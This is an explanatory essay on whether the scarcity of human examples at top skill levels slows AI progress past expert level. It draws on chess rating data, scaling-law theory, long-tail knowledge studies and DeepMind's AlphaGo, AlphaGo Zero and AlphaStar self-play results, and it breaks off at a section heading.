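# Scarce examples at the top of human skill, and whether AI improves beyond expert level

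## What the human range is and why its top leaves few examples

AI models learn much of what they can do from human work, such as books, web pages, computer code and recorded games. Nearly all of this work comes from people who are far from the best in their field, because few people are near the top. Does AI improve more slowly as it approaches and passes the best humans, because fewer and fewer people are good enough for it to learn from?

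Some researchers expect AI progress to slow wherever examples are rare. Others think a model no longer needs examples once it can practise and get feedback. Still others think that running out of human data will slow AI only once, or that the main problem lies in fields where only an expert can tell good work from bad. *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), from Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, treats the shortage of data as a key objection to forecasts in which AI takes over AI research and speeds up its own progress. On safety, a commenter under the LessWrong post *LLMs may find it hard to foom* ("foom" is slang for explosive self-improvement) argues that slow progress around human level would make the outcome of the first battle of wits between people and AI less certain, and might give some warning of dangerous behaviour.

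### Placing skill on a scale

The human range on a task runs from a beginner to the best living person. Skilled professionals are at expert level, somewhere in the upper part of the range, and "top-human level" means the best few people in the field. Several scales can measure where a person is in the range, and a big step on one can be a small step on another.

A performer's percentile is the percentage of people they beat, and their rank is their position counting down from the best person. The standard deviation (SD) is a unit of distance from the average. On a bell curve, someone 1 SD above average beats about 84% of people. Moving from the 99th to the 99.9th percentile takes about three quarters of an SD, while the slightly larger percentile gain from the 50th to the 51st takes only a fortieth.

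*What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, an essay from the AI safety group Redwood Research, uses both rank and standard deviations (SD) to guess at AI progress past the human range. Its example is a profession of 2 million people, where the median member ranks 1,000,000th. One SD above the median is roughly rank 300,000, 2 SD is 50,000, 3 SD is 2,700, 4 SD is 63, and 5 SD is just above the best person in the profession. Progress can also be measured by factors of rank, so that going from 1,000th to 100th counts the same as going from 100th to 10th. On the same bell curve, the first tenfold climb from the median covers 1.6 SD, while the last, from 10th to first, covers about half an SD.

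Elo ratings measure playing strength in games, and the gap between two players' ratings predicts their result. If the gap is d points, the stronger player's expected score per game is 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)), with a draw counting as half a point. A lead of 100 points predicts 64% of the points and a lead of 400 predicts 91%, wherever the two players are on the scale. *The range of human intelligence*, from AI Impacts, a project that collects evidence on the future of AI, puts the human range in chess at about 800 for a beginner to 2800 for a world champion. *Chess_db* (Angelopoulos and Wielemaker, 2026) gives 2840 for the best human and about 3645 for Stockfish, a leading chess program. By the formula, the best human would take about one point from a hundred games against Stockfish, though this figure is rough because engine and human ratings come from largely separate pools of opponents.

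A claim that AI "slows down near the top" means little without a stated scale, because equal steps in Elo are very unequal in other units. *What is average anyway* (2019), a post on a chess blog, sorts about 350,000 rated players into bands of 100 points. The fullest band, which starts at 1700, holds 34,483 people, while the 2700 band holds 35 and the 2800 band holds 4. A program that gained a steady 100 points a year would overtake a tenth of all players going from 1700 to 1800, but only one in 10,000 going from 2700 to 2800, so its progress would seem to stall when measured by percentile. Yet the first step would cut the number of players still ahead of it by a fifth and the second by nine tenths, so its progress would seem to speed up when measured by rank.

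The same gain in skill takes people more effort at higher levels. On Lichess, a free online chess site, most players rated 800 to 1000 gain 100 points in a few months of activity, while most players rated 1600 to 2000 need four years or more, according to *How long does it take to get good*.

Percentile, rank and SD also share the weakness that they only compare people with other people. A participant in the LessWrong discussion *How broad is the human cognitive spectrum* notes that only a few mental tests allow an absolute measure, such as vocabulary or digit span (how many digits a person can repeat back). Another point in the same discussion is that feats like inventing general relativity cannot settle how wide the human range is, because people pick them for being at its extreme end. Even if the range were narrow, some feat would be at the top and look impossible to everyone else.

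### Counting the examples

For the supply of examples, rarity is what matters, so the SD is the natural unit. Suppose that skill follows a bell curve and that everyone writes the same amount. A large collection of training text might hold 10 trillion tokens, a token being a word or a piece of one. The collection then divides like this:

| Distance above average | Share of people beyond it | Drop from the row above | Tokens they wrote |
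|---|---|---|---|
| 2 SD | 1 in 44 | | 230 billion |
| 3 SD | 1 in 740 | 17 times | 13.5 billion |
| 4 SD | 1 in 32,000 | 43 times | 320 million |
| 5 SD | 1 in 3.5 million | 110 times | 3 million |

The drop gets steeper because the height of a bell curve falls as e^(−x²/2), where x is the distance from the average in SD. The exponent grows with the square of the distance, so each further SD divides the height by a larger number. Three million tokens is about 2 million words, or twenty-odd books. If a model needed a fixed amount of text to learn each further SD of skill, it would have plenty at 3 SD and almost none at 5.

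This is a toy model, and it goes wrong in several ways that do not all push in the same direction.

Experts produce more than their share of the work in their field. Good mathematicians publish for decades, while most people never publish any mathematics. ChessMonitor's *Chess.com vs. Lichess* (2025) illustrates the scale in chess, which has about 1,400 active grandmasters, the holders of the game's highest title. At most 728 of them have played on Lichess in any one month. In May 2020, grandmasters played 128,000 games of bullet there, a format that gives each player about a minute for the whole game. That is an average of at least 175 games each. But nobody plays their best chess with a minute per game, so a large amount of work from experts need not include much of their best.

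Developers also discard poor text and use methods that multiply the good text. This raises the average quality towards what Forethought calls the human-quality ceiling, roughly the best data that experts and their existing work can readily supply. Filtering can make excellent work a much larger share of a model's training data, but it cannot create more excellent work.

Skill may not follow a bell curve. AI Impacts cites a 1957 finding by William Shockley that the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive ones, who were also the most numerous. In one sitting of the Putnam, a hard mathematics competition for students, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. These results suggest that a few people may produce far more of the top work than a bell curve would predict. However, they measure output and test scores, and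 a small advantage in skill can produce a large advantage in either. The chess blog's table departs from a bell curve in the opposite direction. It has 39 players rated 2700 or above, while a bell curve with the same average and spread would have around 550.

The useful supply is smaller than those 3 million tokens for two further reasons. Someone who is 5 SD above average at one thing writes mostly about other things, so only some of the tokens would show that skill. People also usually publish only the finished product. Forethought gives the example of financial models built in Excel, where a collection may contain many completed spreadsheets but no record of how an expert built one.

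### A real count from online chess

The scarcity of top-level examples can be measured in chess, because almost every online game carries both players' ratings. Lichess publishes its rated games, and its archive for January 2023 holds 103,178,407 games of standard chess. For the same month, Angelopoulos and Wielemaker counted 311,327 games, or 0.3% as many, in the Lichess Elite Database, a selection of games by strong players. The share is also 0.3% for the period from January 2023 to November 2025, with 9.9 million games in the elite database and 3.3 billion in the full archive.

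*Introducing the Lichess Elite Database* defines elite games as those in which a player rated 2400 or more met one rated 2200 or more, excluding bullet games. The full archive includes bullet, so the elite share of the slower games must be higher than 0.3%. A forum post, *Rating/Percentile distribution of different time controls*, reports that a 2200 rating is also rarer in slower formats. It is at the 98th percentile in rapid games, the 96th in the faster blitz format and the 93rd in bullet.

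The share of chess games that count as strong play depends heavily on where the rating cutoff is set. *Lichess question* (Schröder, 2019) found that both players were rated 2200 or above in under 1% of the games in several monthly files from 2019. *Predicting Human Chess Moves* (Zhong, Huang and Greenberg, 2025) sampled a tenth of the July 2024 games in each of seven rating bands, which gave about half a million games or more per band. This implies that at least 5 million games that month, over 5% of the total, had an average rating of 2250 or higher. That share is hard to reconcile with Schröder's figure, even allowing for the five years between them. The safest reading is that strong play makes up between a few games in a thousand and a few in a hundred, depending on who counts as strong.

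None of these cut-offs comes close to top-human level, and quality is uneven even above them. Angelopoulos and Wielemaker looked at the longest games in the January 2023 elite file and found many that the players had not taken seriously. They expect serious players to keep far smaller collections of much better games. *Mixture of Masters* (2026), a project to build language models that play like particular grandmasters, gathered about 61,000 of its chosen players' games from three sources, reaching back to 1984. The average rating was 2,817. The Lichess archive holds 7.95 billion games, about 130,000 times as many. That ratio is only a rough guide to how scarce top-level games are, because the project picked its players and did not try to collect every game at that level.

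The imbalance also affects training. Siu and Istead (2026), in *UniMaia*, used 5.2 billion Lichess games to build a model that imitates human players of a requested strength. Most active players on the site have ratings between about 900 and 1900, and ratings above 2500 are comparatively rare. The model therefore gets much more training signal about ordinary club play than about very strong or very weak play. To compensate, they thinned out the crowded rating bands, which makes the proportions more even but doesn't add any strong games.

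### How models learn, and what they need from people

How much this matters depends on how a model learns. Large language models learn in three main ways, which developers usually combine.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model goes through a very large body of mostly human text and code, predicting each token from the ones before it. After each batch of predictions, the training procedure adjusts the model to give the actual next tokens a higher probability. The aim is to predict the text accurately regardless of who wrote it, so if a beginner made a mistake, the correct prediction is that mistake. Pretraining requires trillions of tokens, which is more than top experts can supply.

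Imitation learning means training a model to reproduce what demonstrators did. Pretraining fits this broad definition, but developers also train on smaller sets of demonstrations that they have picked or paid for. Forethought notes that OpenAI has reportedly hired former investment bankers to build financial models as training examples, and data companies such as Scale AI have moved from crowd workers towards experts with credentials. These demonstrations require skilled people's time. Developers can buy a lot of it at expert level, but at top-human level there may be only a handful of people to ask, and they tend to be busy.

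In reinforcement learning (RL), a model makes attempts at a task and training adjusts it towards the attempts that score well, so nobody has to show it a good solution. People still have to provide tasks and a way of scoring attempts. The model also has to be good enough at the start for some attempts to score better than others, because if every attempt fails in the same way, there is no better attempt to reinforce. Human work can also supply the tasks, as when the startup Mechanize builds practice tasks from real software systems.

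Chess shows the difference between imitation and RL with a single network design. The open-source engine Leela learned by RL from games against itself, following the method of DeepMind's AlphaZero. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) instead trained Leela's network design on human games from Lichess, to match the moves people make, good or bad. The mean rating on Lichess was 1525, and a tenth of players were rated above 2000. Self-play needed nothing from human players except the rules of the game. Siu and Istead note that self-play, combined with a search through possible continuations, took AlphaZero past human strength.

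Self-play works in chess because the rules determine who won. Chess is a verifiable task, meaning that a computer can check the result. Writing a formal proof and writing code that comes with tests are also verifiable tasks. An essay or a research plan has no such check, so a person or another model has to judge which attempt was better.

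## The case that learning slows where examples are rare

Scarce examples slow AI down only if a model needs many examples of each thing it learns. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed a rule that connects scarcity to slower learning. They wanted to explain why a language model's average error falls smoothly as developers add data, even though particular abilities often appear suddenly.

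### Learning skills in order of frequency

In this theory, knowledge and skill come in indivisible pieces that a network either has or lacks. Some pieces help with prediction more often than others, and a well-trained network learns the most useful ones first. The frequencies follow a power law. If you rank the pieces from most to least used, the chance that a random training example uses the piece ranked k is proportional to k^−(1+a), where a is a positive number. With 1+a = 1.5, the 100th piece is used about 1/32 as often as the 10th.

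The other ingredient is a threshold. Suppose the network must see at least τ examples of a skill before it learns it. Rarer skills have fewer examples in the training set, so there is a last skill, ranked n, that just reaches the threshold. For a training set of D examples, this gives

n ∝ (D/τ)^(1/(1+a))

If 1+a = 1.5 and the threshold is 100 examples per skill, a million training examples contain enough examples of about the first 245 skills. Ten times as much data raises that to about 1,140. To learn ten times as many skills, 2,450, the network needs about 32 million examples, because 10^1.5 is about 32. Another tenfold increase in skills takes about a billion examples.

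Michaud and colleagues first checked the theory on an artificial task that they designed to fit its assumptions. The task mixed 500 small puzzles. In each one, the network had to tell whether the number of ones in three particular positions of a string of bits was odd or even. Some puzzles came up much more often than others, following a power law with an exponent of 1.4. As the training set grew from 10,000 examples to 5 million, the networks solved more puzzles, roughly from most to least common, and the number solved approximately followed the formula. However, a puzzle that was ten times rarer took only about 6.5 times as many training steps to learn, when the theory implied ten.

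The evidence from real text is weaker. In Pythia, a family of open language models, error fell with model size at a rate that implied an exponent of about 1.08. Michaud and colleagues sorted 10,000 of the smallest model's correct predictions into groups that seemed to use the same parts of the network, and treated each group as a skill. The group sizes fell with an exponent of about 1.24. The researchers put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, and the same sorting method gave about 1.1 on the artificial puzzles, where the true figure was 1.4. With exponents of 1.08 and 1.24, learning ten times as many skills would take 12 and 17 times the data, respectively, so the 1.5 in the worked example may be too high for ordinary text.

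Under a power law alone, each tenfold increase in skills requires the same multiple of data, so a developer who can keep multiplying the data will keep getting those increases, with no special slowdown near the top of the human range. The slowdown appears if a model also needs a fixed number of examples from people beyond each skill level. Because human skill follows a bell curve, going from 3 to 5 SD then takes about 4,700 times the data. Above the level of the best living person, Forethought describes the reservoir of human data as empty, so the developer has no examples to multiply.

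Training repeatedly on the same text would not help either. In the version of the derivation in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), repetition adds no new rare skills, so the amount of distinct data limits what a model can learn.

### How well models learn rare facts

Facts are the easiest case to test, because researchers can count how often each one appears in the training data. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) did this for trivia questions in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*. For a question about the city where Dante was born, they counted the training documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM-176B, a large open model of the time, got about 25% of questions right when there were around 10 such documents and over 55% when there were around 10,000, a gain of roughly 10 percentage points for every tenfold increase in examples.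 The counts are rough, because in a sample of 300 documents that the researchers read, only a third contained enough to answer the question and another 27% had something relevant.

This pattern might arise because rare facts are harder for some other reason. To check, Kandpal and colleagues trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions, which removed about 30% of the training text. Accuracy fell significantly on the questions that originally had many relevant documents, so the documents themselves made a difference.

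"Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge" gives reasons to doubt that scale will fix the problem. Collecting a few times more data usually brought small gains, and new sources tended to lack the same facts. When facts were ranked by how many documents supported them, the rankings from five separately collected datasets correlated at 0.87 to 0.97. Larger models did better, but on the measured trend, BLOOM would need over 10^18 parameters to match people on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents. That is more than five million times the size of the largest model tested, so the estimate depends on extending a straight-line trend far beyond the data.

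Image models followed a similar pattern. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) compared how well 34 models performed on 4,029 concepts with how often each concept appeared in their training data, across five datasets. Each further gain of the same size required multiplying the number of examples by the same factor. This held when the researchers removed from one dataset the 50 million training images most similar to the test images, and when they used entirely synthetic images and captions.

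Both studies used models that are now old. A test from May 2026 covers newer ones. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, ranging from subjects with millions of published works to ones with fewer than 50. They then checked about 8,900 references against online catalogues. Their formula for accuracy is

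quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

Here P is the number of parameters in the model, S is the number of works on the topic, and α, β and γ are constants fitted to the results. The function σ turns any number into a score between 0 and 1, so gains shrink near both ends of the scale. For 16 models from four open families, size and topic frequency together explained 60% of the variation in quality.

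So rarity still matters in newer models, but size compensates for it better than Kandpal and colleagues' extrapolation suggests. In the middle of the scale, ten times as many works on a topic raised the score by about 0.08, while a model ten times larger scored about 0.22 higher in three of the four families. On those figures, a model a little over twice as large would make up for a topic being ten times rarer. This estimate may understate the effect of rarity, because each model could give any ten references. A model could list the most famous paper on an obscure topic, and the score would not show how little other work it could recall.

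Smith and colleagues also measured how steeply frequency falls from the most common research topics to the rarest. Across 65,026 concepts in a catalogue of scholarly work, it fell with an exponent of 1.23, almost the same as the 1.24 that Michaud and colleagues found inside a language model. The match could be chance, because the second figure is uncertain. Within the catalogue, the exponent ranged from about 1 for broad fields to 3 or 4 for niche topics. At an exponent of 3, learning ten times as many things would take 1,000 times the data. If expert skills follow the same pattern, the most specialised ones could take far more data to learn than a single exponent for all text would imply.

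Rarity can also affect reasoning. *In Search of the Long-Tail* (2023) used logical rules to generate statements about unusual subjects, to which a language model assigns low probability. GPT-4 was 21% worse at spotting false statements about these subjects than about common ones, and the other models tested had larger gaps. GPT-4 is now several generations old, but *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, a survey by Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), concludes that models still fail on rare and specialised knowledge, even though scaling has improved their average performance.

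### How much data a new skill takes

In June 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made a similar argument about professional skills in *The data black hole at the center of AI*. He argued that models had improved mainly because developers gave them more and better data. He was unsure whether they had become much more sample-efficient, meaning that they needed less data to reach a given level of skill. Patel has since come to expect faster progress.

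A person who takes in 2,000 words an hour will have seen about 200 million tokens by adulthood, while developers train frontier models on tens to hundreds of trillions. Patel calls this close to a millionfold difference, but that fits only the upper part of the range. The ratio is 50,000 at 10 trillion tokens and reaches a million at 200 trillion.

Even after pretraining, teaching a model each new skill, whether polishing Word documents or reviewing company mergers, takes at least hundreds of people to write example answers, marking guides and explanations of their reasoning. Patel thinks developers need so many expert demonstrations because RL works only if some of the model's attempts succeed. The model may then make hundreds or thousands of attempts at each practice task, whereas a student might try a textbook problem once or twice.

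If training AI in each skill takes hundreds of experts, no developer could find enough of them at the top human level. Patel's essay is about ordinary professional work, where the outlook for AI is much better because developers can train inefficiently for common tasks and spread the cost over billions of uses. Patel expects AI to have more trouble in jobs that regularly involve problems unlike anything in the training data.

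As further evidence that data drives progress, Patel notes that open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. Competitors can copy data by collecting a leading model's answers, but they can't copy its training methods that way. The short gap is suggestive at best, since methods also spread through published papers and researchers who change jobs.

A LessWrong post, *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, disputes the comparison with people. A teenager who learns to drive in a few dozen hours has already spent nearly two decades learning how objects move and what other people are likely to do. The post cites a 2018 experiment in which researchers changed the graphics of a simple video game so that players could no longer recognise the objects. Players took over 20 minutes to complete the altered game, compared with under 2 minutes for the original. Language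 models also learn quickly when they have the right background, and can often pick up a new notation from one example.

Patel replies that prior knowledge might justify the amount of data used in pretraining, but a pretrained model still needs large amounts of expert data for each new skill. A trained programmer doesn't need a hundred teachers to learn another programming language. The two sides may be describing different kinds of learning, since using an unfamiliar notation within one conversation is a much smaller achievement than becoming reliably good at a profession.

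Model size can explain only part of the gap. The post points out that larger models need less data to reach the same error, and that the human brain has around 150 trillion connections, perhaps 15 times the rumoured parameter count of one of the largest models. Patel accepts the general point but calculates, from a published scaling law, that even an infinitely large model would reduce the data needed only about tenfold, while the gap is 50,000-fold or more.

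In the comments, the researcher Steven Byrnes accepts that it is unfair to compare 30 hours of driving practice with a self-driving system's entire training. But he argues that even after the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading, no existing general-purpose algorithm could learn to drive from 30 hours of practice. The post's author estimates about a 60% chance that a much larger version of an existing game-playing system could learn to drive as well as a person if allowed about two years of real driving experience, which is far more than a teenager gets.

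This disagreement matters for the quantization model because its formula depends on the amount of data (D) and the threshold of examples needed to learn a skill (τ) only through their ratio, D/τ. A model that needs 1/32 as many examples per skill gains as much as one with 32 times the data. Michaud and colleagues treat the threshold as fixed, but if a model's existing knowledge lets it learn each new skill from fewer examples, the scarcity of examples near the top of human skill would matter less. Patel's evidence suggests that the threshold for professional skills is still high.

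An exchange on an online forum anticipated part of this argument. One participant wondered whether going beyond the top 0.1% of human intelligence would require some undiscovered ingredient. Another thought it more likely that passing top-human level would take more expensive data than catching up to it, because models had been getting a head start from human data. He or she did not expect AI to slow down greatly, though, because by the time further improvement became harder, AI would also be accelerating the growth of data and computing power. Even if each improvement requires more of these resources, progress need not slow if their supply also grows. The statistics of rare examples describe only how much each improvement requires.

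### From rare examples to top performance

A fact or skill can be rare without being hard. When Kandpal and colleagues gave people the background text for each question, people were most accurate on the questions with the fewest relevant training documents. Questions about obscure subjects tend to ask for simple facts, and the articles about those subjects are shorter. Language models also did well on these questions when the researchers gave them the right paragraph, so much of their difficulty came from not having memorised the answer.

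Hard problems, however, can consist entirely of common steps. Multiplying two 20-digit numbers mentally is difficult, but every step uses the multiplication table. Few people will have published the product of any particular pair, but a learner that knows the method doesn't need to have seen it. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) repeats a distinction between arbitrary and systematic facts. A model has to see the year in which Stephen King published *The Shining*, because that fact is arbitrary. It can use a rule to work out that 2.345754 is less than 8.754, even if it has never seen those numbers together. Most of the long-tail studies test arbitrary facts, whereas proofs and chess moves are closer to the systematic kind.

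Top performance may mostly consist of combining common skills well. If two skills each appear independently in one document in a thousand, only one document in a million will use both. A model that must learn the combination as a separate skill then needs a thousand times more data than it needs for either part, but a model that can combine the parts by itself needs no extra data.

Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that their theory treats skills as independent, although some probably build on others. Most of the tokens they examined also seemed to draw on several skills. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) describes other explanations for the order in which models learn, including one in which broad training supplies the foundations for a narrow skill. If so, general text could make a rare expert skill easier to learn even if it contains few examples of that skill.

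Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, looked for such dependencies directly. They tracked 53 simple tasks and 38 combinations of them during the pretraining of nine models. One combination turns "write" into "WRITING" by adding "-ing" and capitalizing every letter. The models mostly learned a combination after its parts, and they learned the whole set of tasks in similar orders, with an average rank correlation of 0.81 between models. But knowing the parts was not always enough, and accuracy on combinations that involved reversing a word usually stayed near zero throughout training. The models were small, with at most 13 billion parameters, and the tasks were far below expert level.

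Progress could also take less training than the quantization model implies if skills build on each other. According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), that model predicts the effect of network size well but usually underestimates how quickly performance improves with more training steps. In the paper's alternative, the Domino model, a network learns skills one after another. With some common training algorithms, training time then grows in proportion to the number of skills, so learning ten times as many would take ten times the training, rather than the 32 times in the worked example. The Domino model is also a simplification and doesn't match every observed scaling result.

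Some evidence even suggests that rare examples are especially useful for going beyond the data. Uzunoglu and colleagues trained models on materials science and genetics datasets and varied the share of facts that appeared only once. They then asked the models for chemical formulas or DNA changes with particular properties, and counted exact matches with results published after the models' training data ended. Datasets with more one-off facts consistently led to more matches in two families of models.

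Their explanation is that a model trained on many one-off facts gives more probability to statements it has never seen. Some of those statements are discoveries and others are false. If half of the plausible new statements are true, the model will produce one falsehood for every discovery. This shows that an example too rare for a model to memorise reliably can still contribute to new results. It doesn't refute the threshold theory, because recovering a formula is different from mastering a skill.

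Top performance can also come from doing ordinary things more reliably. Imagine a task with 100 routine steps, where one mistake ruins the result. Someone who gets each step right 99% of the time will complete the task 37% of the time, while someone who gets each step right 99.9% of the time will complete it 90% of the time. The second person looks far more skilled, even if both know the same things. A model could in principle make the same improvement by practising common steps.

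The argument from rarity is stronger for skills that only the best people have and that aren't combinations of common skills. A leading scientist's sense of which question is worth several years of work might be an example. We don't know how much of top performance depends on such skills, and we can't find out by counting facts in a training set.

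## The case that practice with feedback replaces human examples

An agent that can try something, get a score and try again makes its own examples, whereas the argument from rarity assumes that someone has to show a model each skill. The examples match the agent's current level, so they improve as it does. A Go program as strong as the best living player can play hundreds of thousands of games against itself in a day, many more than that player will leave for others to copy. People who hold this view see nothing special about the top of the human range, because examples don't become scarcer there for such an agent.

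The main evidence for this view comes from game-playing programs that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built between 2015 and 2019. These systems are old and work differently from language models, but they offer unusually clear comparisons because DeepMind trained some versions on human games and others without them.

### AlphaGo and its human games

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, trying to surround territory. A typical position allows about 250 moves and a game lasts about 150, so no program can check every line of play. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) started with imitation learning to teach AlphaGo which moves were worth considering. They trained a network on 30 million positions from KGS, an online Go server, to predict the move the human player chose. It predicted 57% of moves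 correctly in positions it had not seen, compared with a previous best of 44%.

A copy of this network then practised against earlier versions of itself. After each game, training made the winner's moves more likely and the loser's less likely. The copy eventually won over 80% of its games against the original, which had only imitated people. Without looking ahead, it won 85% of its games against Pachi, a program of solid amateur strength. An earlier network that had learned only from human moves won 11% against Pachi.

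AlphaGo also needed a network to estimate who would win from a given position, and there were too few human games to train it well. Successive positions in a game differ by one stone and share the same result, so the network memorised how particular games ended. Its error was 0.19 on the games it had trained on and 0.37 on new ones. The researchers replaced the human games with 30 million positions, each from a different game that the practised network had played against itself. The error was then 0.226 on the training positions and 0.234 on new ones, so the network was no longer just memorising.

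During a match, AlphaGo combined these parts in a search. One network suggested moves, the search followed them several moves deep, and the other network helped to judge the positions it reached. The imitating network, although the weaker player, made better suggestions for the search than the practised one. Silver, Huang and colleagues guessed that this was because people consider a varied set of promising moves, whereas RL concentrates on a single best one. AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0 in October 2015. In March 2016 a stronger version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1.

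### AlphaGo Zero and its stronger teacher

In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained AlphaGo Zero without any human games. The program began by playing at random, and DeepMind (2017) described it as its own teacher. Its network could learn from the program's own play because the search it guided chose better moves than the network did alone.

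In each position, the network gave every move a probability and estimated who would win. The search used these guesses to explore 1,600 continuations, which took about 0.4 seconds, and spent more of them on moves that turned out well. How often it tried each move gave a new set of probabilities, usually better than the network's first guesses. The program chose its move from the new set and played on until the rules determined a winner. Training then adjusted the network to make this quantity smaller:

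(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a)

Here v is the network's estimate of the result, and z is the actual result, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The sum covers every move a, where p(a) is the network's probability for the move and π(a) is the search's. (The full formula also has a small penalty on large network weights.) The quantity is smallest when the network predicts the result correctly and gives, without searching, the probabilities that the search took 1,600 continuations to find. A better network makes the next search stronger, which gives the network better examples to learn from.

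The first training run took three days and 4.9 million games. AlphaGo Zero overtook the version that beat Lee Sedol after 36 hours, and after 72 hours it won a match against that version 100–0. A second run with a larger network took 40 days and 29 million games. This program beat AlphaGo Master 89–11, and Master had itself won 60 online games out of 60 against top professionals. The Elo ratings come from a tournament that allowed five seconds per move:

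| Program | Trained on human games? | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat Fan Hui | Yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol | Yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | At the start | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero | No | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | No | 3,055 |

The last two rows show how much better the teacher was than the pupil. Search added 2,130 points to the same network.

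AlphaGo Zero's 100–0 win over AlphaGo Lee can't be credited entirely to learning without human games, because DeepMind had also improved the network's design. In a separate test, two design changes added about 600 points each, compared with AlphaGo Zero's lead of 1,446 over AlphaGo Lee. Master is a fairer comparison because it used the same learning method and network design as AlphaGo Zero, though it started from human games and also relied on some hand-built descriptions of the board. Either difference could explain why Master rated 327 points below AlphaGo Zero, but starting from human games at least gave it no lasting advantage.

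For the most direct comparison, DeepMind trained a second network of AlphaGo Zero's design on human games. The training formula was the same, except that π put all its weight on the move the person had played and the result of the game counted for less. This network predicted 54.3% of professionals' moves correctly, against 49.0% for the self-taught network after three days and 51.3% for the larger one after 40 days. Yet the self-taught program was beating the human-trained one within its first 24 hours of training. It also evaluated positions better, predicting the winners of professional games with an error of 0.177 against 0.207.

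A professional's move is not always the best one, and a network trained to predict human moves is penalised whenever it chooses a better one. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered several standard corner sequences from human play and later came to favour previously unknown variations. Human beginners soon learn about ladders, long chains of forced captures, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only late in training.

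DeepMind still supplied some human knowledge. It gave the program the rules and the scoring system, and the training used the fact that a rotated or reflected board is equivalent to the original. But the program learned without human examples, which become scarce near the top of human skill. AlphaZero extended the approach to chess and the Japanese game shogi in 2018.

### StarCraft and the value of a human start

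Practice alone did much worse in StarCraft II, a video game in which players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time while seeing only part of the map. A program has about 10^26 possible actions at each step, and a game takes thousands of steps. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) described how DeepMind's AlphaStar used both human games and practice.

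Suppose a program has learned to fight with ground troops in a strategy game. If it then builds a few aircraft, it will use them badly and lose more often, so training will discourage aircraft long before the program learns to use them well. A good air strategy takes thousands of suitable actions in a row, and random experiments will almost never produce them.

AlphaStar therefore began by imitating recordings of human games. During RL, it was sometimes rewarded for following a strategy from a human game, and it was penalized for drifting too far from the imitating network. DeepMind also had to keep training from cycling through the same strategies, since strategy A can beat B and B can beat C while C beats A. DeepMind built a league of almost 900 versions of AlphaStar, some of which were trained only to find weaknesses in the others.

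Trained by imitation alone, AlphaStar had an average rating of 3,699, above 84% of human players. After 44 days in the league, its ratings ranged from 5,835 to 6,275, depending on which of the game's three races it played, and it ranked above 99.8% of players. On a bell curve, it rose from 1 standard deviation above average to about 2.9. It didn't need games by players at that higher level who had already worked out each strategy, but these results don't show that it could beat the best few professionals.

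Vinyals and colleagues then removed the human data in a smaller experiment with one map and one pair of races. The full method reached a rating of 1,540, imitation without practice reached 936, and practice without human data reached only 149, well below the 418 of the game's built-in "Very Easy" opponent. Longer training might have helped, but the gap is so large that self-play clearly could not quickly replace what the system learned from human games.

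### From games to experience of the world

David Silver, who led much of the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern RL, have extended the argument to AI in general. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) divides recent AI into periods. RL systems first mastered games and other simulations, but never messy real problems. Language models then became useful at a huge range of tasks by learning from human data, but developers largely gave up on programs that discover things for themselves. Silver and Sutton expect the next period to combine the breadth of language models with the self-discovery of AlphaZero, which they credit with new strategies that changed how people play chess and Go.

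"Welcome to the Era of Experience" argues that human data is reaching its limit in mathematics, coding and science. Developers have used, or soon will use, most of the data good enough to improve a strong model, and existing text cannot contain theorems or technologies that nobody has thought of yet. The paper also argues that any fixed method of generating artificial data will fall behind as the model improves, whereas data from an agent's own attempts gets better as the agent does.

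Supporters of this view have their best example outside games in AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024. It began with around 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated 100 million more, about a thousand for each human proof, while interacting with a program that checks proofs.

Silver and Sutton also say that progress from human data alone is "demonstrably slowing", but give no measurements to support this. The argument for experience doesn't really depend on this claim, because practice could take models further even if they were still improving steadily by imitation.

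Developers often train language models on human judgements of their answers, and a model that learns this way can't discover a strategy that its judges fail to appreciate. Silver and Sutton want scores that come from consequences instead. A cake recipe, for example, would be scored by someone who ate the cake, rather than by an expert who read the recipe and predicted how it would taste. A model trained on the expert answers of 300 years ago would have approached every physical problem in Newton's terms. More imitation of those experts would not have corrected it, because people got past Newton by testing his ideas against the world.

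By early 2026 Silver had left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, a company that intends to build AI that learns from experience. Its first funding round was reportedly about a billion dollars. In a Heidelberg talk covered by Physics World, Silver argued that giving AI the knowledge people already have does not answer the deepest question in AI, which is how it can learn to solve problems for itself.

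### What practice needs

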